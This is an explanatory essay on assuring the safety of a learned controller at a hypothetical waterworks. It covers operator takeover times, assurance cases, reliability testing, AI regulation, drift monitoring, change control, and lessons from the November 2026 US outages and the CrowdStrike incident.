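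The paper's abstract reports that the AI increased situational awareness, but its results section reports lower awareness in the AI group. The AI group also had trouble recovering the plant when many alarms went off at once. This is discouraging because Bainbridge's review of older cockpit research suggested that automatic help is most useful when people are busiest. The groups were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

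A nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues cite had more favourable results. In it, 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. With a support system, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time. Advice can help people diagnose a fault, at least when it is correct.

Explanations may not help operators catch an AI system's mistakes, although HFES wants AI systems to explain each recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites research linking more elaborate explanations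 to stronger over-reliance.

Other kinds of information may work better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people got better at telling when to follow the AI once they could see how certain it was, but charts of its past performance didn't help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives reasons for its answer when the user trusts it too little and for a different answer when the user trusts it too much.

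The most useful explanation for an operator is probably one they can check. For example, an operator can easily compare "The level is 4.70 m, so at full inflow the reservoir overflows in five minutes" with a gauge. A fluent account of how the controller weighed prices against demand is harder to check, and may only make a wrong command more convincing. CISA and ASD's ACSC say it is an open question whether current methods of explaining AI are adequate for operational technology.

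Designers can also have the system check the AI's advice before operators see it. The AI in the formaldehyde plant calculated an exact setting for a valve or pump, but the screen showed that number only if it fell within a range calculated by a simpler model that experts had built. Otherwise the operator saw only the range.

The evidence on skill loss is weaker. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but they give no measurements. In Balepur and colleagues' web-game experiment, students who used an agent learned less in an afternoon, which is different from losing a skill over years. Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade is still a good enough reason to make operators practise, because practice is a small burden compared with a failed takeover.

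### Working out how long a takeover can take

Designers who overestimate what an AI component can do create what *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) calls a latent functionality gap, in which people unexpectedly have to step in without the time or resources to do so. Designers can look for such gaps by calculating how much time each hazard leaves for people to respond.

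The waterworks' operators have too little time to prevent an overflow, because water at the guard's trip level can spill in less than four minutes. Bainbridge says that the response to very fast failures must be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable. The guard must therefore respond to high water by itself.

With the frozen sensors, the operators have longer. The reservoir takes 56 minutes to empty, but if the pumps stop just as the two-hour peak begins, the operator can't wait that long, because the level keeps falling even after the pumps restart. If the operator restarts them after *t* seconds, the level at the end of the peak, in metres, is

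4.00 − 0.0012t − 0.0002(7,200 − t) = 2.56 − 0.001t

This reaches zero when *t* is 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes. The pumps also have to start gradually so that the disinfectant dose can keep up, which leaves about 40 minutes.

Suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to respond to the alarm, 15 to 30 to work out what is happening (borrowing Bainbridge's figure for getting a feel for a plant), and 5 to start the pumps. The total is 25 to 40 minutes, so someone on site would have just enough time. An engineer who lives 20 minutes away would be too late. The owners can keep someone on site during the morning peak or speed up the diagnosis.

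### Displays, practice and authority

An independent display would make the diagnosis quicker. Bainbridge recommended directly wired instruments for the most important information and computer screens for the detail. At the waterworks, a float could drive a dial on the control room wall without using any computers. The screens should also show how old each reading is and sound an alarm when the data stop arriving, which FirstEnergy's charts did not do. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI's outputs with other sensors and their own senses, which here could mean opening a hatch and looking at the water. The dial would be another instrument to maintain, and it would sometimes disagree with the screen for no good reason.

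Operators can keep their skills by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. At the waterworks, they could do this with the guard on, and the owners would pay a little more for electricity. Some operators may welcome it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control whenever the managers weren't there. When manual running is too risky or expensive, operators need a simulator. A crude one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and for a reservoir with straight walls a spreadsheet would probably do. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should include general methods of diagnosis as well as set responses.

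Everyone also needs to know who is in control. At FirstEnergy, the operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. MISO was supposed to coordinate the region but had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy, although the Task Force concluded that it should have issued instructions anyway. At the waterworks, a panel light could show whether the AI, the fallback controller or a person is running the pumps. The operator on duty should be able to switch off the AI without asking anyone. Otherwise, the operator may be blamed for a machine they had no right to stop.

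Overruling the guard is more dangerous, because the guard may be right. The owners could require the operator to read the independent dial first and a colleague to confirm the reading by phone. This would take a few of the 40 minutes, but a tired operator would be less likely to flood the neighbourhood by restarting the pumps under a full reservoir.

### Trials before the design is final

The 40-minute budget is an estimate until real operators have tried to meet it. HFES recommends that developers show, in realistic conditions and with representative users, that people can detect an AI's failures and safely take control in the time available. The trials should allow for low alertness and competing tasks. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not meet this standard because they left out the sensor fault. HFES also recommends new training whenever the AI software changes, because operators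 may otherwise expect it to behave as it did before.

The waterworks designers could build a copy of the control room screens and display the false reading of 4.80 m on it near the end of a night shift, while the operator is also answering the phone. They should not warn the operator about the fault. A dozen such trials would be too few to measure how often takeovers fail, but they could reveal that nobody looks at the dial or that the restart procedure is hard to find. If several operators take longer than 40 minutes, the designers can still move the dial, add a different kind of sensor, or have the fallback controller restart the pumps when the dial's float shows low water.

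## Gathering enough evidence to switch the system on

Before the learned controller starts running the pumps, the waterworks' owners have to show that the guard, the fallback controller and the operators together make it safe enough. Their evidence includes the operator trials, the hazard analysis, the valve timings and the old drawings of the pipes. A regulator or another independent reviewer then has to judge whether the owners are right.

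Engineers assemble such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby list it as the last of eight steps for developing a system such as an autopilot. The case helps the regulator decide whether to permit the system to operate, and it gives outsiders a definite argument to challenge.

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim such as "The waterworks is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers restate it in measurable terms and divide it into subclaims until evidence bears directly on each one. In Bloomfield and colleagues' method, a claim with no justification counts as an assumption.

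### A small case for the waterworks

The top claim is that the waterworks is safe enough with the learned controller running the pumps. Suppose the owners and the regulator agree that, for overflow, "safe enough" means no more than one flood in 500 years on average. With two demands a year, the guard may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
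| The guard stops the inflow in time on at least 999 of 1,000 demands | Two engineers' review of the program, simulated demands, valve timings | The valve may slow down with age |
| The fallback controller keeps the town supplied after it takes over | Calculations of the recoverable states, a month of running on it alone | It uses the same level sensor as the guard |
| If a false high reading stops the pumps, an operator restarts them within 40 minutes | A dozen unannounced trials on a copy of the control room screens | A dozen trials are very few |

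Bloomfield and colleagues call such reasons for doubt "defeaters" and distinguish two kinds. A maintenance record showing that the valve once took 300 seconds to close would be evidence that the first subclaim is false. If the engineers had timed the valve only when it was new, the subclaim might still be true, but their timings would be weak evidence for it ten years later.

Reviewers can look for defeaters by writing a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. This seems worth the effort, since both reviewers of the Cambrian line's signalling computer missed its single point of failure.

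The subclaims support the top claim only if the list of hazards is complete and nothing except the pumps can fill the reservoir. The engineers need to write down and justify these two assumptions too, because no test of the guard would reveal a forgotten pipe into the reservoir.

The figure of 500 years also depends on the learned controller giving no more than two unsafe commands a year. If it gave two a day, the same guard would let the reservoir overflow about every 16 months. The owners can enforce the limit without relying on the AI by programming the guard to keep the controller switched off for the rest of the year after a second trip. This would take a few lines in the protective program, but the town would pay more for electricity in a year when the controller was shut off.

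### How many tests the guard needs

If the guard fails on each demand with probability p, and the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if the guard handles 3,000 demands without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, meaning that a worse guard would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. In general, n successes and no failures give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

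Waiting for real demands would take far too long, so the engineers have to simulate them. They could build a test rig that feeds false sensor readings to the protective controller and records whether it sends the right commands. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed five minutes per simulated demand.

| Target | Successes needed | At two real demands a year | On one test rig |
|---|---|---|---|
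| 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 | 150 years | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 years | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 years | 3½ months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1.5 million years | 29 years |

Ten days of testing on a rig is practical, but the result is meaningful only if the tests resemble real demands. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must select them at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system meets in use. Simulating the same steady rise at full flow 3,000 times would in effect be a single test of a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. The engineers need to vary the inflow, the town's demand, the noise in the readings and the faults that set off each demand, in realistic proportions. They also need a reliable way to tell whether the guard responded correctly each time.

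Some faults appear only after a program has run for a long time. A program might store a little more data every day until its memory fills up after three months. A rig that restarts the program for each test would never reveal this. The rig also leaves out the real valve and contactor, which need tests of their own.

If the guard fails even once, the engineers will want to correct the fault. They then have a different program, so strictly they should start counting again from zero.

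By the same arithmetic, the weakest part of the waterworks' case is the evidence about its operators. If all 12 operator trials succeed, the engineers can be 95% confident only that operators fail less than about 22% of the time. (With so few trials, 3/n is slightly too pessimistic.) Suppose a false high reading stops the pumps during the morning peak once in ten years. Then, however good the guard is, the engineers can't rule out the town running dry about once in 45 years.

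Reducing the 22% to 2% would take about 150 successful trials. Four operators would each face nearly 40 of them and soon stop being surprised. This is a strong reason to have the dial's float restart the pumps instead.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight.

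A billion hours of testing would take one aircraft about 115,000 years, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than a century. Even a billion hours without failure would give weak reassurance. If engineers know nothing else about a system and treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, then after n hours without failure, the chance of another m hours without failure is n ÷ (n + m). After a billion failure-free hours, the chance of another billion is therefore only 50%. Under the 3/n rule, 95% confidence that the system fails less than once per billion hours would require three billion hours without failure.

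Driverless cars may need to be nearly as reliable. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which at an average of 30 mph is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. A hundredfold improvement would mean about three fatal accidents per billion hours.

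Engineers still certify airliners, and the safety record suggests they are right to. They can do so because they also examine how the aircraft's systems work, and use tests to confirm what they have concluded from the design. With an AI component, they have much less to examine. The National Academies report points out that the training data in effect specify what a learned component should do. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Formal methods do not yet scale to large networks, so engineers mostly have to verify such a component by testing it. The part of the system that needs the most testing is therefore the one they understand least, which is another reason to base the waterworks' case on the guard.

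### Giving credit for a well-understood design

Engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with their prior confidence in a design. They start with a probability that the design contains no fault that could make it fail in use. They then update this probability as tests succeed, making worst-case assumptions about anything they don't know.

Suppose the waterworks' engineers are 95% confident that the guard's design has no such fault. If it does have one, the guard fails on each demand with an unknown probability q. After n successful tests, the chance that the guard also handles the next m demands is

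[0.95 + 0.05(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [0.95 + 0.05(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest answer. If q were large, the guard would probably have failed a test already, and if q were tiny, a fault would hardly matter in the years ahead. The worst value is in between, where a fault has a good chance of going undetected in the tests and causing a failure later.

Over a working life of 30 years, the guard would face 60 demands.

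| Simulated demands passed | Chance of handling all 60, knowing nothing about the design | Chance if the engineers were 95% confident in the design |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | At least 98.7% |
| 600 | 91% | At least 99.8% |
| 3,000 | 98% | At least 99.96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the benefit as a factor of ten, meaning that n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Under the formula above, the chance of that happening is at least 96%, compared with about 9% for a system whose engineers know nothing about its design.

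However, most of this comes from the initial 95%. Before any testing, it already implies at least a 95% chance that the guard never fails because of its design. If the engineers could justify only 50% confidence, the chance of at least one missed demand in 30 years would rise from about 0.04% to 0.55%, even after 3,000 successful tests. Reviewers should therefore spend at least as much time on the reasons for the 95% as on the test results.

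Those reasons could be fairly good at the waterworks, because the guard's program is short enough to read and prove correct, and the physics of the reservoir is simple. Nobody could offer similar reasons for the learned controller, so its owners would have to rely on the much weaker figures in the middle column. The engineers have to allow separately for wear, as with the float switch.

### Starting with a limited release

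Engineers can switch a system on before they have enough evidence to cover its whole service life. In a method called bootstrapping, they first gather enough evidence to justify running a few copies for a short period. If nothing fails, they use that experience as evidence for a larger release.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a product must eventually work for a billion hours without a dangerous failure. In the first year, the few copies in service run for only 100,000 hours in total. With well-founded confidence in the design and the factor of ten, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that first year, and ten test rigs could complete them in six weeks. If the first year goes well, its 100,000 hours of experience could support up to a million hours in the next.

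This works best for a manufacturer with many customers. One waterworks would gather only 20 real demands in ten years, which adds very little to 3,000 simulated ones. A hundred waterworks with the same guard would gather 200 a year, provided they all used it in similar conditions and reported what happened.

The waterworks' owners can still limit the harm if their evidence is wrong by starting cautiously. They could first let the learned controller calculate commands without connecting it to the pumps. It would calculate 2,920 commands in a month, but a controller that gives two unsafe commands a year has about an 85% chance of giving none in a given month. A month without unsafe commands therefore shows little about rare mistakes, although the trial might expose a controller that makes them every day. The owners could next connect the controller in the daytime only, with staff on site and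 a ceiling of 4.00 m to give them more time to prevent an overflow.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts bootstrapping when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence in the design. But he points out that early users bear more risk than later ones, who benefit from the early users' experience. In the first year, engineers know only enough to expect no failure in that year.

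Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at the start, but they consider this ethical if the risk is acceptable from the first day. They compare it to the British ALARP principle, which requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. In their account, engineers show that the initial risk is tolerable, and experience then lowers their estimate further.

The reply is sound if the design evidence shows that the risk is tolerable. An owner who hopes the first year will supply the missing evidence is doing what Koopman objects to. A waterworks' early users are the people who live there, and they can't wait for the second year as someone buying a new car can. That makes a low ceiling and daytime operation worthwhile, even if the calculations don't require them.

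Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past. A software update, a new housing estate or a failure in service can break that assumption, so the owners need to keep collecting evidence after the system goes live.

### Safety standards and AI

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, though many industries have more specific standards. It defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 allows a failure on up to one demand in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter, reaching one in 10,000 at level 4. For equipment that acts more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The waterworks' guard is in this second group, and its target of one flood in 500 years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, falls within level 2.

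The standard covers the whole life of the equipment, including hazard analysis, design, checking and maintenance. At higher levels, it recommends more rigorous methods and requires more independent assessors. This approach works well for a 200-line guard but poorly for learned components, because many of the methods depend on tracing each part of a program to a written requirement. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI even to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

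ISO and IEC addressed AI more directly in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which considers three uses. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help develop a safety function. The waterworks is an example of the second, which departs least from established practice. A technical report contains no binding requirements, and the two organisations have been working on a more formal specification, TS 22440.

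The US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards depend on where the software is used. Waterworks owners should be similarly cautious about a vendor's certificate for a pump controller, because the vendor did not examine their reservoir.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for certifying future civil aircraft. It reduces the task to deciding whether the specifications capture what the system must do, whether the finished system meets them, and whether everything else in it is harmless. Engineers might be able to settle all three questions for the guard. The last is especially difficult for a learned network, because nobody can identify the parts that serve a requirement and then check the rest. In 2024, EASA, the EU's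 aviation regulator, published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but left more independent systems for later.

### The American profile and the European law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance specifically for AI in critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, outlines the planned contents. The profile is meant to help operators choose safety practices and explain their needs to suppliers. It will cover predictable behaviour, rigorous testing, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, meaning that a system loses performance gradually instead of collapsing. One example is a plant monitor that checks for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified it.

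These aims fit the waterworks closely, but the note gives no failure rates, test methods or thresholds. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main web page on AI, still listed the profile as a concept note after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST has moved faster on security, and its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision from September, adds water systems to the industries it introduces. The guide could help the owners protect the guard from attackers, but it does not cover how to judge a learned controller.

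The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but it doesn't require any particular form of redundancy.

The duties on human oversight are more specific. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. The company that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For infrastructure, however, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, so an independent review of the assurance case may happen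 only if someone else demands it.

It isn't obvious that the waterworks' controller would count as high-risk. Its purpose is to save money, and the guard that protects people contains no AI, but a controller malfunction could still endanger people. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to *next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

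The owners have more time to find out than they expected. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The amendment removed machines and their AI safety components from the rules that apply directly, which Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

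In *Load-Bearing*, a study of American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn against waiting. They compare the spread of AI to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and note that the utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect mistakes to become prohibitively expensive to correct once AI is part of the infrastructure. The European timetable gives owners little incentive to act early, because the Act has a grace period for systems already in use. A waterworks that switches on its controller before December 2027 may not have to meet the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes the design.

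## Monitoring the running system and controlling changes to it

An assurance case describes the waterworks as it was when the owners switched the controller on. Afterwards the valve wears, the town grows and suppliers update the software, so the case can become wrong without anyone noticing. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe the same problem in telephone networks, where a change in conditions can invalidate a decision that was acceptable. They propose recording the assumptions each decision depends on and monitoring them while the network runs, but have not yet tested this.

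Designers have to prepare for such monitoring before launch, because engineers can add a meter to a running plant but can't recover readings from before it was installed.

### Logs that can reconstruct a decision

After the Iberian blackout, some owners had no record of why their plants had disconnected. To avoid this, the waterworks could log, for every command, the time, the readings the learned controller received, its software version, the flow it requested, the guard's response and the resulting flow. It should also log the guard's own level reading, because the controller's readings alone would not show that its sensor was stuck. A separate recorder could collect the entries from the controller and the guard through one-way links, so that a fault in the recorder couldn't disturb the guard.

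At a kilobyte per command, a year's log is about 35 megabytes, so there is no good reason to delete old entries. The clocks on both sides must agree, because a one-minute error could make the guard appear to have acted in time when it hadn't.

With such an entry, engineers can give the same readings to the same version of the controller and check that it requests the same flow. Then they can change one reading at a time. If raising the electricity price changes the request from full flow to none, the price was decisive. This narrows down what to fix, though it doesn't explain how the network works. Engineers can only run these tests if the owners keep every old version of the controller.

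Replaying a decision is harder when the AI is a language model, because its answers are partly random. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn that the software for *ADMITBench*, their framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, doesn't record the seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Anyone who wants to repeat an answer exactly has to save the seeds separately.

### Detecting drift

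Drift is the gradual loss of an AI component's accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. It's easiest to detect in a component that makes forecasts, because staff can later compare each forecast with the actual value. For the pump controller, nobody learns what the ideal flow would have been, so staff have to check whether conditions in the town still resemble those in the training data.

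They can calculate what the town draws from the flow meter and the water level. If *q* is the inflow, the draw *d* is

d = q − 500 × (rise in level per second)

With full inflow and a level falling by 0.0002 m a second, the town is drawing 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 m³/s.

Suppose a new housing estate raises the average morning draw from 0.60 to 0.62 m³/s, and the draw varies from one morning to the next with a standard deviation of 0.03 m³/s. The rise is too small to notice on a single morning. But if the mornings vary independently, the average of 30 mornings has a standard deviation of about 0.0055 m³/s (0.03 ÷ √30), so the rise is easy to detect. A three-week heatwave would also raise the average, so staff should look for the reason before they conclude that the town has changed.

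It is safer for the owners to freeze the controller and treat retraining as a change that needs approval. If they let it keep learning from new data, they would be running a new, untested controller every day.

### Two indicators for the waterworks

A safety performance indicator is a measurement that warns when a claim in the assurance case is failing. Each indicator needs a threshold and an action that staff have agreed on in advance, because people under pressure can easily find reasons to delay.

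| Indicator | What the case assumes | Warning | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the inflow to stop, tested monthly | At most 180 s | 165 s: service the valve within a month | Over 180 s: switch off the AI and lower the guard's trip level from 4.77 m to 4.65 m until the valve is repaired |
| Draw in the morning peak, averaged over 30 days | 0.60 m³/s | 0.62 m³/s: find the reason and raise the required reserve from 1.44 m to 1.73 m | 0.65 m³/s: let the fallback controller run the pumps until engineers have retrained and retested the AI |

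The lower trip level leaves enough time for a valve that takes up to 300 seconds to operate. The reserve is higher because, as calculated earlier, a draw of 0.62 m³/s exceeds full inflow by 0.12 m³/s, which lowers the level by 1.73 m over two hours.

Guard trips are too rare to give an early warning. If the normal rate is two a year, it could take a couple of years to tell a doubled rate from bad luck. A slow valve shows up at the next monthly test, before any water spills.

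### The US outages of November 2026

Several large American computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, describe what stopped working and what officials and companies said about it. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay also had an outage that week. The table's third column gives explanations from the systems' owners or their contractors, and the last column gives claims by other people.

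| Date | What stopped | Owner's or contractor's explanation | Reported link to security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including email and Teams | A software defect dating from July | Only a general claim by unnamed sources |
| 13 November | Flight departures across the United States | Incompatible network routers | Only a general claim by unnamed sources |
| 16 November | Chase's online banking and some payments | A software bug | Senator Mark Warner's office blames faulty patching |
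| Same week | An internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) | No public explanation | Senator Mark Warner's office blames faulty patching |

Microsoft has published the most detail. Its services were down for many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration on the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Three ordinary conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

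The July update containing the defect had passed its load tests, but Microsoft had run those tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, citing Microsoft's preliminary report). Whenever a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one and overloaded that too, much as each plant that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage for its neighbours. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a system meant to contain such failures had also failed.

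The flight stoppage began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, when instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres that control en route traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic control equipment and disrupted radar feeds and communications. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, traced the flood to two types of router that did not work properly together, and said the recent switch from a copper circuit to fibre had made the problem worse.

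L3Harris took several hours to find the source of the outage, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). The company has since promised to invest in better monitoring. Its explanation, a router incompatibility, may not be final. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who told The Washington Post that investigators had not yet settled on a cause.

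### Whether rushed patches were to blame

AI models can now find security flaws much faster than people can, so owners are under pressure to install fixes before attackers use similar models to find the same flaws. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes of this kind. Administration officials said the outages were unconnected. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks, but he repeated an unnamed contact's theory that AI programs were changing code faster than other systems could cope with. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, suspected the same and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He said outside researchers might be able to investigate using public logs.

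The published explanations suggest that rushed patches did not cause the two largest outages. Microsoft's defect had been in service for more than three months, and the FAA's contractor blamed routers and a cable upgrade. A rushed patch is a more plausible cause of the Chase outage, because an FBI official traced it to software the bank had released the same day. But Chase mentioned only a bug, and there is no public technical account of the NSA outage.

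Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*, reports that the 974 security updates in September's batch made some computers unstable. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*, reports that the problems affected remote access, virtual machines and USB audio. Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix.

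Even careful patching becomes risky at this volume. If each fix independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fault, a batch of 170 would have a 16% chance of causing at least one, and a batch of 1,400 would have a 75% chance.

Security specialists disagree about what owners should conclude from the disruption. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blames poor implementation (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). An AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance regards the disruption as an unavoidable phase of repair, like closing a cracked bridge to traffic. He hopes the number of new flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

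Steinhauer and Shah can both be right, because Steinhauer explains why there are so many changes and Shah explains how a bad one gets through. Patching is a burden even for a rich company. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to work on patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff. But owners still choose how many machines receive an untested fix at once. The decline Steinhauer hopes for also depends on new software, much of it written by AI, having fewer flaws than the old.

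### Taking a change through the waterworks

Suppose the housing estate has raised the morning draw to 0.62 m³/s, and the waterworks' engineers want to install a retrained controller. They start with the hazard analysis, even though the pumps, the guard and the possible commands are the same as before. One of the scenarios was a false high reading that stops the pumps just as the morning peak begins, with the real level at 4.00 m. If an operator restarts the pumps after *t* seconds, the level at the end of the peak is now

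4.00 − 0.00124t − 0.00024(7,200 − t) = 2.27 − 0.001t

This reaches zero after about 38 minutes, compared with 43 before. With time allowed for a gradual restart, the operator has about 35 minutes to respond instead of 40. A response was estimated to take 25 to 40 minutes, so the new houses have made a subclaim about people doubtful. No test of the controller would have revealed this.

Next, the engineers test the new controller. They can run it on the past year's logged readings, compare its 35,040 requests with the old controller's, and examine every large difference. But the logged readings don't reflect how different requests would have changed the water level, so the engineers also need to connect the controller to a simulated reservoir, where its own commands determine the readings it receives next. If they also change the guard, the guard's count of successful simulated demands goes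 back to zero.

The engineers then release the change in stages. With only one reservoir, they can't try it on a few sites first, but they can limit the changed controller's authority at first, as they did with the original. Staff should write down beforehand what would stop the release, such as any guard trip or a rise in the number of requests the filter corrects.

Finally, they need a way to undo the change. The old controller should stay installed and ready, and staff should practise switching to it. Microsoft's normal rollback methods could not quickly remove its July defect, because the change was several months old when it caused trouble. Customers had to wait while its engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. The waterworks can also switch to the fallback controller, which doesn't depend on any version of the AI.

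Staff need time to observe the system after each change, so the owners also have to limit how many changes they make. If staff make one change at a time and watch each for two weeks, they can make 26 a year and will usually know which one caused a problem. But a supplier might send hundreds of security patches in a year. The owners have to weigh the risk of leaving known flaws open to attackers against the risk that a rushed patch could break the controller.

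The original design can ease this conflict. The guard has no network connection, so engineers rarely need to patch it in a hurry. The learned controller's computer does connect to the office network, but staff can disconnect it and run the fallback controller for a few days while they test an urgent fix, though they will pay more for electricity. If the learned controller and the guard shared one networked computer, the owners would have to either leave the guard unpatched while they tested the fix or run the guard with an untested fix.

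### CrowdStrike and the size of the first batch

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon protection software. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million of them crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

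CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the new file used 21 input values while the program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value from memory it was not supposed to use, and Windows crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because the checker was also written for 21 values. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but configuration files of this kind went to everyone at once.

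In a staged release, a supplier sends a change to a small batch of machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, independently of the others, then by the 3/n rule a first batch of 3,000 machines has a 95% chance of revealing it. That batch would have been less than 0.04% of the computers that crashed in 2024 because of a faulty CrowdStrike file. The fault was so common that even ten machines would probably have revealed it within minutes. CrowdStrike has since started releasing files of this kind in stages.

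But a large batch reveals a fault only if the machines meet the conditions that trigger it. Microsoft's July update ran on servers worldwide for months without trouble until three conditions coincided. Staging it over a few quiet days would not have revealed the fault. The first batch would have had to include powerful machines under peak load with some neighbouring machines switched off. Those conditions are easier to arrange in a test than to wait for in service.

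A supplier with a hundred waterworks as customers can't rely on a staged rollout to reveal rare faults. If a fault affected one site in 1,000, a first batch of five would have only a 0.5% chance of revealing it, so the supplier has to find such faults in simulation. Staging still protects customers from common faults, provided the first five sites include different pumps, valves and towns.

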